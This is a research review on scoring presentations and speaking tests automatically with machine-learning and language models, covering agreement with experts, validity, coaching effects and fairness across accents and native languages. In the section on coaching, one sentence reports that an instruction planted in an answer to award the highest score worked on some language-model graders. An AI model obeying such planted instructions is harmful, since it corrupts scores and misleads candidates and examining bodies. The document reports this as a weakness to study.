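Across these studies, no criterion is consistently easy for models. Persuasion may be harder than most, since PolyPresentation had its lowest agreement on it and ETS's human raters also disagreed about it. Inconsistent human ratings may therefore partly explain the low agreement.

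### Scoring a talk from its opening

Schmälzle and colleagues tested how much of a talk's transcript is needed for a language model to rate it. Eighty graduate students and faculty members each gave two research talks of 8 to 12 minutes before an audience in virtual reality. After removing incomplete or poor recordings, the researchers had 128 transcripts. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated each full transcript, as well as its first 1%, 5%, 10% and so on, under five prompts.

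The comparison with people was much smaller. Sixty lay raters, in two groups, read the first 20% of 24 transcripts, 12 for each group. Their average ratings correlated with the models' at 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.86). The reported ICCs for the two groups were 0.92 and 0.86. These probably describe the average of about 30 raters, because the Spearman-Brown formula then gives plausible values of 0.28 and 0.17 for a single rater. Averages this reliable contain little rater error, so it can't explain much of the gap between 0.69 and 1. The highest PRMSE consistent with these figures is about 0.69²/0.89 = 0.53, well below the suggested minimum of 0.70.

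This comparison used only the written openings of the talks, so its result concerns how well an opening reads on the page. The researchers had also corrected the transcripts by hand, including errors caused by foreign accents, and tidied up mumbled words. An exam that relied on raw automatic transcripts would lack these corrections, and the speakers most likely to be disadvantaged are those whose speech the recogniser transcribes least accurately.

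The more striking claim is that less than 10% of a talk strongly predicts the evaluation of the whole. These are the average correlations between a model's rating of an excerpt and its rating of the full transcript:

| Share of the talk | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the full-talk rating | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Both ratings come from the same model with the same prompt. If the model gives formal wording higher ratings, it will do so for both the excerpt and the full text, which will raise the correlation even if human judges ignore formality. The table therefore can't show that the opening predicts the mark an expert would give the whole talk.

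The correlation of 0.72 in the last column is also oddly low, since a model should rate three quarters of a talk almost the same as the whole talk. Either the endings changed the ratings greatly or the ratings contained much random error. Random error would also make the correlations level off after 10%, because no excerpt can correlate highly with a noisy full-talk rating. Rating each full transcript twice would have shown how much of this levelling-off was due to random error.

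In earlier work, Chollet and Scherer also predicted evaluations from short audio and video excerpts of informal, impromptu talks by 45 speakers. Even if excerpts predict marks well on average, an exam scored from them would not count a strong conclusion or a muddled middle section. Candidates who knew this would have reason to polish the first minute and neglect the rest.

### Does adding video help?

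Sümer and colleagues give the clearest answer for trained models, because they tested each source of information separately. In the first round of a German contest, 160 school students presented a scientific topic of their own choice. Weeks later, 91 of them gave a second talk on an assigned topic, microplastics, with 40 minutes to prepare. The researchers trained models on the first round and tested them on both. The first-round tests kept each student's data out of the training set. These are the correlations with the raters' marks for one type of model, gradient boosting:

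| Input | First round | Second round, whole talk | Second round, 16-second segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Face | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Body | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

In the first round, combining all three worked better than using the voice alone, though a different type of model reached 0.56 with only the voice. In the second round, the voice alone worked better than the combination, apparently because the model had learned things about faces and bodies that didn't carry over to the new task. The marks covered only body language and voice, so video should have been more useful here than in most exams.

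In the TED study, adding face and body to voice raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.65. Michelson and Peleg got the 0.65 by scoring each talk on its best five seconds, after trying other ways of combining the segments. Averaging the segments gave 0.63.

Even 0.65 is low, given that the dataset had 290 hours of speech and left out the middle third of talks, which are the hardest to classify. View counts also depend on the topic and the speaker's fame, so labels based on them measure popularity instead of skill, which limits how useful the large dataset is. The network's face and voice measurements came from models built to recognise individual people, and the paper doesn't mention preventing speakers who gave several talks from appearing in both the training and test data.

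The Persian study appears to support video more strongly, since its index of voice and gesture correlated at 0.84 with the ratings of 20 instructors. Each of the 11 speakers gave the same scripted talk three times: seated, standing, and with encouragement to gesture. The average index rose from 13.5 to 29.5 to 76.6 out of 100. From these averages and the published standard deviations, one can estimate how much of the variation in the index came from the speaking conditions:

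$$\frac{\text{variance between conditions}}{\text{variance between} + \text{variance within}} = \frac{717}{717 + 248} = 0.74$$

If the instructors had ignored the individual speakers and given every talk in a condition the same rating, proportional to that condition's average index, their ratings would still have correlated with the index at √0.74 = 0.86. The published correlation of 0.84 is therefore no evidence that the index distinguishes better speakers from worse ones under the same conditions, which is what an exam needs. A correlation within each condition would test this, but with only 11 speakers it would be very uncertain.

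Hosseini-Kivanani and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the condition and tested it on talks by speakers who were not in the training data. It classified 51.5% of talks correctly from audio alone, 45.5% from gestures alone and 63.6% from both. With both, it got four more of the 33 talks right than with audio alone. People counted the gestures, so a fully automatic system might gain less from them. The researchers recommend the index for practice, not for judging whether a talk is good.

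None of the language-model studies in the table sent the full recording directly to a model and compared its marks with those of experts. Harsh and colleagues converted voice and movement into words, and PolyPresentation works from extracted evidence such as the transcript and slide timings. Chen, Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate the quality of written feedback from their platform and from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model that accepts images. The platform scored 7.5 out of 10 and Gemini 6.0, but the researchers acknowledge that the comparison may be biased because GPT-5 also runs parts of the platform. The scores also don't measure which system would give more accurate marks.

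### New speakers, tasks and institutions

A model can lose much of its accuracy on speakers who weren't in its training data. Sümer and colleagues cite a voice-based system by Pfister and colleagues that averaged 89% accuracy in classifying speaking skills, but only 61% when the test speaker was left out of training. The lower figure is the relevant one for exams, because a candidate is nearly always a new speaker.

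The second round of the German contest used a new task. The combined correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.41, even though the students had also taken part in the first round, which should have helped the model. Part of the fall may be due to the selection of students rather than the model. The organisers invited the best students from the first round, and correlations tend to be lower when speakers are more alike.

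That can't be the whole explanation, because the mean squared error also rose, from 0.08 to 0.13 on the four-point scale. The first-round correlation of 0.61 and mean squared error of 0.08 imply that the first-round marks had a variance of at most about 0.08/(1 − 0.61²) = 0.13. If the second-round marks were no more spread out, the model was at best about as accurate as giving every student the average mark. It could still rank the students to some extent, but it would have been of little use with a fixed pass mark.

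Sümer and colleagues report a much better result for sorting students into "high" and "low" competence. Accuracy reached 71.3% in the first round and 78.1% in the second. The second figure looks like successful transfer to a new task until one considers how many students were "high". Suppose a share $p$ of students belongs in that group and a model puts everyone there. Its accuracy is $p$. Its F1 score, which combines the share of "high" predictions that are correct with the share of high students it finds, is:

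$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2 \times 0.781}{1.781} = 0.877$$

The published F1 score is also 0.877. The classifier probably put nearly every student in the "high" group and was right 78% of the time because most of these selected students belonged there. If so, it would have been useless for identifying the students who did not.

No study in the table trained a model at one institution and tested it at another. The cameras, accents, rubric and raters' standards could all differ at another university. An examining body that adopts an existing model would therefore need to compare the model's scores with those of its own experts before relying on the published accuracy.

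### Are the samples large enough to rank the methods?

Researchers would need about 300 talks per model to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.70 from one of 0.80, if they tested the models on separate samples. They would need fewer if both models scored the same talks, but the studies of language models compared only 20 or 24 talks with human marks. Researchers have also not tested feature-based models, prompted language models and video models together on the same set of talks.

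Even in a careful study such as Suen and Hung's, the system's accuracy remains uncertain. Its R² (the share of variation in the experts' marks it explains) ranged from 0.48 to 0.61 across seven criteria, and the reliability of the averaged expert marks ranged from 0.78 to 0.89. After correction for rater error, PRMSE for any criterion must lie between 0.48/0.89 = 0.54 and 0.61/0.78 = 0.78. Some criteria may meet the 0.70 minimum and others may not, and all these figures are very uncertain because the final test was small.

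Developers have released newer language models since all of these tests, so the weak results of GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Pro do not show what current models can do. A newer model does not necessarily score presentations better, though. In Harsh and colleagues' small test, Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed less with the experts than the older but larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Larger datasets exist for related tasks. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) uses 631 debate speeches to test language models as judges. Fifteen experienced annotators rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Even if each annotator were as inconsistent as a typical rater in Ishikawa's archive, their average rating would have a reliability of about 0.90. But the models read only text, and only 152 of the speeches came from human debaters. Automated systems wrote the rest, so a model could do well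 partly by recognising poor machine-written speeches.

Becerra and colleagues have released recordings of 50 real classroom presentations by 65 students at one Spanish university. The dataset includes slides, sound, eye-tracking data and marks from teachers and classmates, but only 42 talks have video of the presenter because some students declined to be filmed. The researchers have not yet tested a scoring model on the dataset.

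The marks also need to be used with care. Teachers' and classmates' marks correlated at 0.59 among the undergraduates but at −0.44 among the 19 master's students, where classmates gave 1.6 points more out of 10 than teachers did. A model trained on the master's students' marks for each other could learn to give higher scores to speakers whom teachers marked lower. Each presenter has individual marks from only one teacher, so calculating a PRMSE from teachers' judgements would require more teachers to mark the recordings.

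## Do the scores measure presentation skill?

Close agreement with experts shows that a model can predict their marks. A body that certifies speakers also claims that people with higher scores present better, including in talks no examiner sees, and that the difference justifies passing one person and failing another. Testing specialists set out this reasoning as a chain of claims, called a validity argument, and look for evidence for each.

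### From one talk to a decision

A common version of the chain comes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on his approach, describes four steps from a performance to a decision. Applied to a presentation exam, they look like this:

| Step | Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark reflects how good this talk was | The raters all overrate confident voices |
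| Generalisation | The speaker would get a similar mark for another topic or on another day | The speaker happened to draw a familiar topic |
| Extrapolation | People with higher marks present better outside the exam | A speaker who is fluent in front of a camera struggles with a real audience |
| Decision | The score is a sound basis for passing or failing someone | The pass mark excludes people who would have done the job well |

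Agreement with raters is evidence only about scoring, and it is incomplete evidence because a model also copies any bias the raters share.

Generalisation requires several talks from each speaker, such as the five that each pharmacy student gave in Byrd and Peeters' study. Extrapolation requires evidence from outside the exam. It is plausible for the Taiwanese exam because the topics resemble speeches that principals give at work, but Hsiao and colleagues did not check how well the candidates spoke after they became principals.

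The steps in the chain depend on how the scores are used. *The interpretation-use argument* points out that Kane meant the four steps as examples, and that developers should include whatever steps their own claim needs. Developers of a practice tool claim that its feedback helps people improve, but make no claim about who deserves a licence. *Automated Scoring of Spontaneous Speech Using SpeechRater v1.0* (Xi, Higgins and colleagues, 2008) describes an early speech-scoring system that ETS chose to use for a low-stakes purpose of this kind, marking an online practice version of the TOEFL.

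Studies can also state which steps they test. *Automatic Speaking Assessment*, a study of people learning Finnish and Finland Swedish, names two of the steps in its research questions and proposes that automated scores complement human ones. Nearly all comparisons of presentation models with human marks concern only the scoring step.

### Extra evidence for language models

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that a prompted language model needs more evidence that its scores are valid than a feature-based model does. In a feature-based model, experts can link each feature to the rubric, and training links the scores to human marks. A language model that receives only a rubric and an answer has neither link. Its developers therefore need to justify their choice of model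 and prompt, check that scores stay stable over time, and have experts review the model's stated reasons. They also need to test the model on unusual answers, such as off-topic ones.

Casabianca and colleagues used GPT-4 to score essays from three high-stakes American tests. On all three, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters less well than e-rater, ETS's older feature-based system. The QWKs for GPT-4 and e-rater were 0.76 and 0.88 on the GRE, 0.67 and 0.84 on Praxis, and 0.55 and 0.60 on the TOEFL.

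In a subset of 123 TOEFL essays with two human marks, however, GPT-4's scores correlated more strongly with the second rater's (0.79) than the first rater's did (0.70). Averaging GPT-4's scores with e-rater's raised the correlation to 0.84. The researchers note that these figures, which a testing company could use to argue for replacing human raters, do not show that the scores agree for appropriate reasons. Content experts had judged GPT-4's stated reasons accurate for only 65% of the essays they reviewed.

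Much of the evidence was missing. Nobody had rescored the essays at a later date, compared the scores with reading section results, or examined unusual answers, and the sample was too small to compare groups of test takers. Casabianca and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify reporting GPT-4's scores without e-rater or human marks alongside them. Newer models may well agree better with raters, but developers would still have to collect this evidence for each one. The researchers warn that the cost of doing so could cancel much of the saving from automated scoring.

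There is some direct evidence that matching scores can come with different reasons. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, had seven models mark 30 emails in Chinese by American college students. GPT-4o's QWK was 0.86 with one human rater and 0.90 with the other, about the same as the 0.87 between the two raters. The researchers then measured how similar each model's written reasons were to the first rater's, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning:

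| Model | Same score as the rater | One point apart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

If the three models gave equal scores because they made the same judgements, their reasons should be more alike when their scores match. Instead, their reasons were slightly less alike. The measure of similarity is crude, though, because two comments about the same feature of an email can look similar even when one praises it and the other criticises it.

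### Leaving out part of the skill

Construct underrepresentation occurs when a score leaves out part of the skill it is meant to measure. The clearest example is a model that never assesses whether the speaker's argument is sound. Such a model can still agree with experts, which makes the omission surprisingly easy to miss.

Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to content and delivery, both marks have the same spread, and they correlate at $\rho$. A model measures delivery perfectly and ignores content. Its correlation with the total mark is:

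$$\frac{1 + \rho}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.6, this gives 0.89. Even if content and delivery were uncorrelated, the model would reach 0.71 and meet the 2012 threshold of 0.70 while ignoring half of what the exam was supposed to assess. This disadvantages candidates with a strong argument and weak delivery, who are a minority when content and delivery are positively correlated.

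Something like this probably happened in the Taiwanese exam, where a model predicted the content mark without a transcript. Scoring a whole talk from a short excerpt would have a similar effect.

*Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers* (2008) offers an older example from essay scoring. It compared human and machine scores on several written tasks. On the GRE task that asks students to evaluate an argument, the correlation between two human readers' scores was 0.19 higher than the correlation between human and machine scores. No other task had such a gap. One plausible explanation is that the program measured the quality of the language better than the quality of the reasoning. Unlike that program, current language models can discuss an argument's logic, but this does not show that the logic determines the score.

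A direct test would be to have a speaker record a talk twice with the same delivery, once with a conclusion that follows from the evidence and once with a conclusion that contradicts it. If the content score hardly changed, the model would not be assessing the argument.

Developers sometimes leave out part of a performance on purpose. Liu, McNeney and colleagues at Amazon gave their model transcripts instead of audio because a voice reveals a speaker's gender and accent (*Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*). Using transcripts keeps some unwanted cues out of the score, but in a presentation exam it would also remove vocal expression, which is part of the rubric.

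### Adding something foreign

The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant variance, which can come from room acoustics, camera quality or accent.

Echoes and background noise made automatic transcripts too inaccurate to use in a study of 96 MBA students at a European business school (Hickman, Herde and colleagues, 2023, *Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning*). The study used recordings of an assessment centre, where trained assessors watch people deal with simulated work situations. Each student did 18 three-minute role-plays, such as calming an angry police inspector, and all 18 ran at the same time in one large room. The researchers paid people to transcribe the recordings instead. An exam that relied on the automatic transcripts would have scored many words the candidates never spoke.

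The same study shows how a simple count can stand in for quality. Hickman and colleagues trained ten kinds of model on the assessors' marks, and one of them received nothing but the number of words the student spoke. These are the results for three of the models, with the assessors for comparison:

| Source of the scores | Correlation with the assessors' overall rating | Average correlation with word count |
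|---|---|---|
| Word count only | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| DistilBERT, a small language model | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Counts of words and word pairs, plus a measure of sentence meaning | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Human assessors | – | 0.44 |

The three models are nearly equal on overall agreement, although one of them would give the same score to a helpful answer and to nonsense of the same length. They differ in how strongly their scores correlate with word count, shown in the last column. The assessors' own marks correlated with word count at 0.44, so the researchers treated any model well above that figure as contaminated and chose the model at 0.38.

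Length matters somewhat in a role-play, because a student who barely speaks is unlikely to calm the inspector. But in a presentation with a fixed time limit, the number of words just reflects speaking rate, and a faster speaker is not necessarily a better one. Any study of presentation scoring could include a model based on speaking rate alone. If a complex system agreed with the experts no better than that model did, its agreement would be weak evidence that it measured anything more than speaking rate.

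### The same talk on video, in sound and in writing

Even experts' marks for content depend on how they receive the talk. In *Effect of Modality on Human and Machine Scoring of Presentation Videos*, a conference paper from ETS, Lepp, Leong and colleagues (2020) had three sets of raters score the content of three-minute presentations. One set watched the videos, another heard only the sound, and the third read transcripts. The marks from sound and from transcripts both differed significantly from the marks from video, although the speakers' words were the same.

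Different people marked each version, so some of the difference could come from one group being stricter. Nakatsuhara et al. (2017) made a better-controlled comparison in language testing. The same six examiners marked 36 candidates for IELTS, an English test, under live, video and audio conditions, and the analysis adjusted statistically for strictness. Examiners gave significantly lower marks to audio than to live or video performances. Not every such comparison finds a difference, but these examiners' marks depended on more than the sound.

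The medium can also change how much a particular cue affects ratings. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 106 Americans compared pairs of responses, which half of the participants heard and half read. Both groups rated longer responses higher, but length had a somewhat stronger effect on readers. When participants preferred one response, readers rated the two an average of 41.7 points apart, compared with 27.9 for listeners.

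This creates a problem for developers training a model, who have to decide which content mark is right. Marking from transcripts prevents posture from influencing the mark, but it also removes pauses and changes of tone. A speaker may use these to signal a new point, and without them a reader could think the passage is disorganised. This may be one reason why the transcript readers' scores in the study by Feng and colleagues were so far from the criterion scores.

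Lepp and colleagues trained separate models on text, sound and video features and compared the distribution of their scores with the differences in the human marks. They concluded that developers need to check for and correct bias between these formats. If raters give lower content marks to talks they only hear, a model trained on those marks will seem too strict compared with raters who watched the video, even if it perfectly reproduces the marks it was trained on.

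An examining body should therefore decide what counts as content before it collects any marks, and give raters the format that fits that definition. Raters can mark transcripts if the rubric defines content as the words alone, but they need at least the audio if it also includes how clearly the structure comes across.

### Do the scores predict anything outside the test?

The best evidence on extrapolation comes from two related tasks in which researchers compared automated scores with later or separate judgements of the same people.

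Seven months after the role-plays, the MBA students' instructors rated their performance, teamwork and communication. Hickman and colleagues compared these ratings with the earlier scores:

| Scores from the role-plays | Average for one role-play | All 18 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| The assessor who played the other role | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| That assessor and the model together | 0.28 | 0.55 |
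| All human assessors | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The model was slightly worse than one assessor, but replacing the other two or three assessors with it made the scores almost no worse. This is encouraging, with some reservations. The confidence interval for 0.47 runs from 0.30 to 0.61, and the researchers did not report how well word count alone predicted the instructors' ratings. The model's overall scores correlated with nationality at 0.42, and the assessors' at 0.40. Some students may have been more comfortable in English, which could have raised both their role-play scores and their instructors' opinion of them.

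The difference between the two columns matters for presentations. The correlation was 0.47 with 54 minutes of role-play per student, but only 0.19 with a single three-minute exercise. If the exercises had similar spreads of scores, these figures imply that the model's scores for the same student in two different role-plays correlated at only about 0.11, so a score from one short performance was a very weak predictor of how the student would do in another.

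In Amazon's much larger study, Liu and colleagues asked 3,174 interns and recent graduates, all already hired, to record spoken answers to five workplace scenarios. Forty psychologists scored the recordings on seven skills, including active listening, oral communication and decision-making, with up to six psychologists rating each person. The researchers kept the 1,709 people with at least five raters. They trained a language model on the transcripts of 1,196 of these people and held out the rest to choose between versions of the model and test the result.

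The model's scores correlated with the psychologists' average at 0.66 to 0.74, depending on the skill. This result is probably better than it looks, because the psychologists' marks contained more random error than the published reliability suggests. The reported reliability was 0.91 to 0.94 for the average but only 0.21 to 0.29 for a single rater. By the Spearman-Brown formula, all seven published figures for the average match an average over the whole pool of 40 raters, whereas an average over five or six would have a reliability of about 0.57 to 0.71. The model therefore came close to the highest correlation possible with such marks.

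The correlations with job performance, as rated by the employees' managers, were far lower:

| Compared with managers' ratings (290 people) | Human scores | Model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overall job performance, range across skills | 0.07 to 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Interpersonal and decision-making performance, range across skills | 0.08 to 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| Overall job performance, average of all skills | 0.13 | 0.12 |

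The experts' scores predicted performance no better than the model's, so closer agreement with the experts would not have improved the model's poor predictions.

The correlations were low partly because Amazon had already screened out the weakest applicants and because managers' ratings are unreliable. After Liu and colleagues corrected for both, the model's correlations rose to between 0.17 and 0.25. The correction assumes a reliability of 0.52 for the managers' ratings, a figure taken from earlier research. Even at 0.25, the scores account for only about 6% of the differences in performance. A weak predictor can still be useful to an employer who screens thousands of people. In one job with 135 employees, adding the model's scores to the existing tests raised the variation explained from 2.4% to 5.2%, but that gain was only borderline significant.

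Agreement and prediction can differ this much because correlations don't pass along a chain. If a model correlates with human scores at $r_{MH}$, and human scores correlate with job performance at $r_{HJ}$, the model's correlation with job performance can lie anywhere in this range:

$$r_{MH}\,r_{HJ} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{MH}^2)(1 - r_{HJ}^2)}$$

For the average of the seven skills, the model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.76 in the final test data, and the human scores correlated with overall job performance at 0.13. Given these two figures, the correlation between the model's scores and job performance could be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.74 (0.10 ± 0.64). Agreement with the experts is therefore almost no evidence by itself of how well the model predicts an outcome, which can only be determined by comparing the model's scores with that outcome.

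A study reporting a correlation of 0.76 with expert marks has therefore not shown that high scorers will speak better at work. Presentation scores may still predict performance better than Amazon's did, because a software engineer's performance depends on much besides speaking, and the employees were volunteers with nothing at stake who spoke for only about three and a half minutes in total. The model's scores for oral communication, the skill closest to presenting, had its highest correlations with both kinds of performance, at 0.17 and 0.21.

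The right outcome to compare scores with also depends on what the scores are for. A certificate in public speaking is meant to show only that its holders speak well, so the natural check is to have new audiences rate their talks some months later. An employer who rejects applicants because of a presentation score assumes that the score predicts job performance, and needs evidence that it does.

### Coaching to the model

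Validity can also decline after an exam is introduced. A cue such as varied pitch may be a good sign of skill while speakers ignore it. Once candidates learn that it raises their score, some will practise only that cue.

Suppose a cue correlates with skill at 0.60 and has a variance of 1. Coaching then raises the cue by different amounts for different candidates, regardless of their skill, and $v$ is the variance of these gains. The correlation falls to:

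$$\frac{0.60}{\sqrt{1 + v}}$$

If $v$ is 1, the correlation drops to 0.42, and candidates who can afford a coach have an advantage. If everyone gains the same amount, $v$ is zero and the ranking doesn't change, but more candidates will reach a fixed pass mark without presenting any better.

Some coaching improves the skill itself. Ochoa and Dominguez (2020) ran a randomised trial with 180 students, some of whom practised with a system that gave automated feedback on their presentations. When a human expert later marked a new presentation, the students who had used the system did slightly better, though the effect differed between aspects of presenting. Practising what a machine measures can therefore partly carry over to what an expert values. These students were trying to learn, and candidates who want only a higher score might gain less.

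Developers of essay scoring take the problem of cues seriously. According to Hickman and colleagues, ETS has repeatedly redesigned its models for TOEFL essays to reduce the influence of length, even though human marks also correlate with length. In their own study, students who gave short replies of agreement tended to get lower scores from the model in two of the role-plays, and the researchers suggest that candidates avoid such replies. A candidate could follow that advice without getting better at handling a complaint.

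Candidates can be coached to impress human raters too. Hickman and colleagues note that popular books tell candidates how to behave in assessment centres. Speaking coaches also know that a confident manner impresses examiners. Teaching to a rubric is legitimate when the rubric describes the skill well, because a student who learns to organise a talk to earn marks still learns something useful.

Human and automated scoring still carry different risks. A human examiner may notice that a gesture looks rehearsed, and a trick that works on one examiner may irritate the next. A model rewards a cue equally for every candidate, so a trick that one coaching company discovers could work for all its clients. Language models also have a weakness that people lack. Casabianca and colleagues found that including an instruction to award the highest score in an answer worked on some models but not others.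 But once developers find a cue that candidates exploit, they can change the model for everyone at once, which is harder to do with a large group of examiners.

An examining body can have experts mark a random sample of talks each year without seeing the model's scores. If the model's average rises while the experts' stays the same, candidates are probably learning the model's cues faster than they are learning to present.

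## How can one test whether a scoring model is fair?

A fair model can give two groups different average scores, because the groups may differ in skill. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) reports that human raters in a large test of spoken English gave German speakers an average of 3.35 out of 4 and Japanese speakers 2.29. If the German speakers spoke better English, a model that closed this gap would be unfair to them. A model can also be unfair when the averages are equal. If one group presents five marks better than another on average, but the model deducts five marks for that group's accent, the averages match and everyone in the better group gets five marks too few.

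Nor is it enough that everyone faces the same program. Allison Koenecke, who studies speech recognition at Cornell Tech, made this point in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025): a biased model leads to different outcomes for different people even if all of them use it. An examining body therefore has to ask three separate questions:

- Do the model's scores differ from the human marks more for one group than for another?
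- Do groups get different scores from the model when their true scores are equal?
- Are the human marks themselves biased?

### What the usual tests compare

| Test | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SMD within each group | The group's average model score and its average human mark | Errors that cancel out within the group |
| Difference at equal true score | Model scores of people from different groups whom raters consider equally good | Any bias that the raters share |
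| Error size | The average squared error in each group | Whether the errors help or harm the group |
| Prediction of a later outcome | How well people from each group with the same score later perform | Bias in the measure of later performance |

The SMD is the most common of these, according to Johnson and McCaffrey's chapter on fairness in Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023). The 2012 guidelines flag a group if its SMD is above 0.10 in either direction. Comparing the size of the errors across groups would reveal mistakes that cancel out in a group's average. But the errors include the raters' random error, so a model will look less accurate for a group whose talks the raters find harder to agree on.

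The test at equal true score comes closest to the usual meaning of fairness, that equally skilled speakers can expect equal marks. Statisticians call this condition separation:

$$M \perp G \mid T$$

Separation, $M \perp G \mid T$, means that among speakers with the same true score $T$, the model's score $M$ does not depend on the speaker's group $G$. Sufficiency is the reverse condition, $T \perp G \mid M$, so people with the same model score have the same average true score whatever their group. Real models can rarely meet both conditions, although each sounds reasonable.

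### Same scores, different verdicts

Suppose two equally large groups have average true scores of 80 and 60. The model accounts for 60% of the variation in true scores and, like any model that minimises squared error, it moves its predictions towards the overall average of 70. It treats both groups alike, so its average score for a speaker with true score $T$ is:

$$70 + 0.6 \times (T - 70)$$

| | Group A | Group B |
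|---|---|---|
| Average true score | 80 | 60 |
| Average model score | 76 | 64 |
| Average error | −4 | +4 |
| Average model score when the true score is 70 | 70 | 70 |

By the average error, the model is unfair to group A. By the comparison at equal true score, it is perfectly fair. Johnson and McCaffrey derive the general rule, which in simpler notation is:

$$\text{average error of a group} = -(1 - \rho^2)(\mu_{\text{group}} - \mu_{\text{all}})$$

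Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's scores and the true scores, and each $\mu$ is an average true score. The error disappears only if the model is perfect or the group's average true score equals the overall average.

A developer could add 4 marks for everyone in group A and subtract 4 for everyone in group B. This would make the average errors zero, but a speaker in group A with a true score of 70 would get 74, while a speaker in group B with the same true score would get 66.

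The original scores also fail on sufficiency. If true scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10, people with a model score of 70 have an average true score of about 76 in group A and 64 in group B. Inaccuracy alone will therefore make speakers from group A do better later than their scores predict, so a comparison with later performance can flag a model that treats everyone alike.

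### Six native languages

Loukina, Madnani and Zechner found the same conflict in a real scoring system. They used answers from 4,452 people, divided equally between six native languages, and kept back 188 people per language for testing. The model used 77 measurements of delivery and language, and its scores correlated at 0.71 with the human marks. The gap between the model's score and the raters' score, measured as model minus rater, was 0.11 points lower for German speakers than for Spanish speakers. But when German and Spanish speakers had the same human marks, the model scored the German speakers 0.16 points higher.

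Johnson and McCaffrey warn that comparing the model's scores for speakers with equal human marks can make a fair model look unfair. A single human mark contains random error, so speakers with equal marks may have different true scores. German speakers are better on average, so a German speaker with a 3 is more likely to have been undermarked, while a Japanese speaker with a 3 is more likely to have been overmarked. An accurate model will correctly give the German speaker a higher score.

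The published figures allow a rough estimate of what a model that ignored native language would have produced. If $\Delta$ is the difference between a group's average human mark and that of the Spanish speakers, the expected differences are:

$$\text{overall: } -(1-\rho^2)\,\Delta \qquad\qquad \text{at equal human marks: } \rho^2 (1 - r)\,\Delta$$

Two raters' marks correlated at 0.66, which makes $\rho^2$ about 0.71²/0.66 = 0.76. The reliability $r$ of one mark within a language group is about 0.58, lower than 0.66 because people in the same group differ less.

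| Native language | Average human mark | Overall: found | Overall: expected | At equal marks: found | At equal marks: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.74 | 0.06 | 0.04 | not significant | −0.06 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| German | 3.35 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | not significant | 0.15 | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| Korean | 2.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

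For four of the five languages, the results are close to those of a model that treats everyone alike, so the apparent advantage for German speakers is probably an artefact. Japanese speakers, the exception, scored about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower than expected on both comparisons, including the one where the original analysis found no significant difference. Either the model scores them too low or the raters were generous to them. The estimate assumes that rater error is equally large in every group, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bias.

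Johnson and McCaffrey recommend statistical methods that estimate raters' error from answers marked twice and correct for it. They tried two such methods on three written reading questions, each with at least 16,000 answers from American schoolchildren. For one question, one method gave strong evidence of unfairness and the other gave none (p = 0.13). This difference hardly matters, because the largest gap between ethnic groups on that question was 0.06 points on a three-point scale, and even a gap that small can be statistically significant with so many answers.

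### When the experts are biased

All these tests treat the human marks as correct apart from random error, so a model that has learned the raters' bias against one group's accent can pass them all. Its SMD is zero, it treats speakers with equal true scores equally (because the true score is only the average mark raters would give), and its errors are no larger for this group. It also passes the test against later performance if the people who judge that performance dislike the accent too. A model without the bias would fail because it would appear to overmark people with the accent.

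Listeners respond to speakers' accents. *Public Speakers With Nonnative Accents Garner Less Engagement* (Zewail, Sepehri and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which American adults heard the same Canadian-Iranian speaker give the same talk in either a North American or a Persian accent. The experiment had 462 participants, and a repeat had 916. Listeners found speakers with nonnative accents colder, less trustworthy, less competent and harder to follow, according to ESSEC Knowledge's *Does your accent shape your impact?*, a summary from the business school where Sepehri works.

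The effect of accent can also depend on gender. In the Australian National University's *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women*, 153 listeners rated the employability of 30 voices. They rated women with Anglo accents highest, ahead of men with Anglo accents, and women with non-Anglo accents lowest. Comparing all women with all men would have partly hidden this. Spence, who led a 2022 meta-analysis of accent bias in hiring, concludes that wider prejudices appear to influence hiring decisions through the way applicants speak. Trained examiners with a rubric may be less biased than these listeners, but an examining body would have to check whether they are.

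Ratings of TED talks show how hard it is to prove bias from existing marks. *FairyTED* (Acharyya, Das and colleagues, 2019) analysed viewers' ratings of 2,383 talks. Viewers were more likely to call men's talks "ingenious", "fascinating" or "jaw-dropping", and more likely to call other speakers' talks "courageous". *FairyTED* treats these differences as bias, but they could also arise because men and women spoke about different topics.

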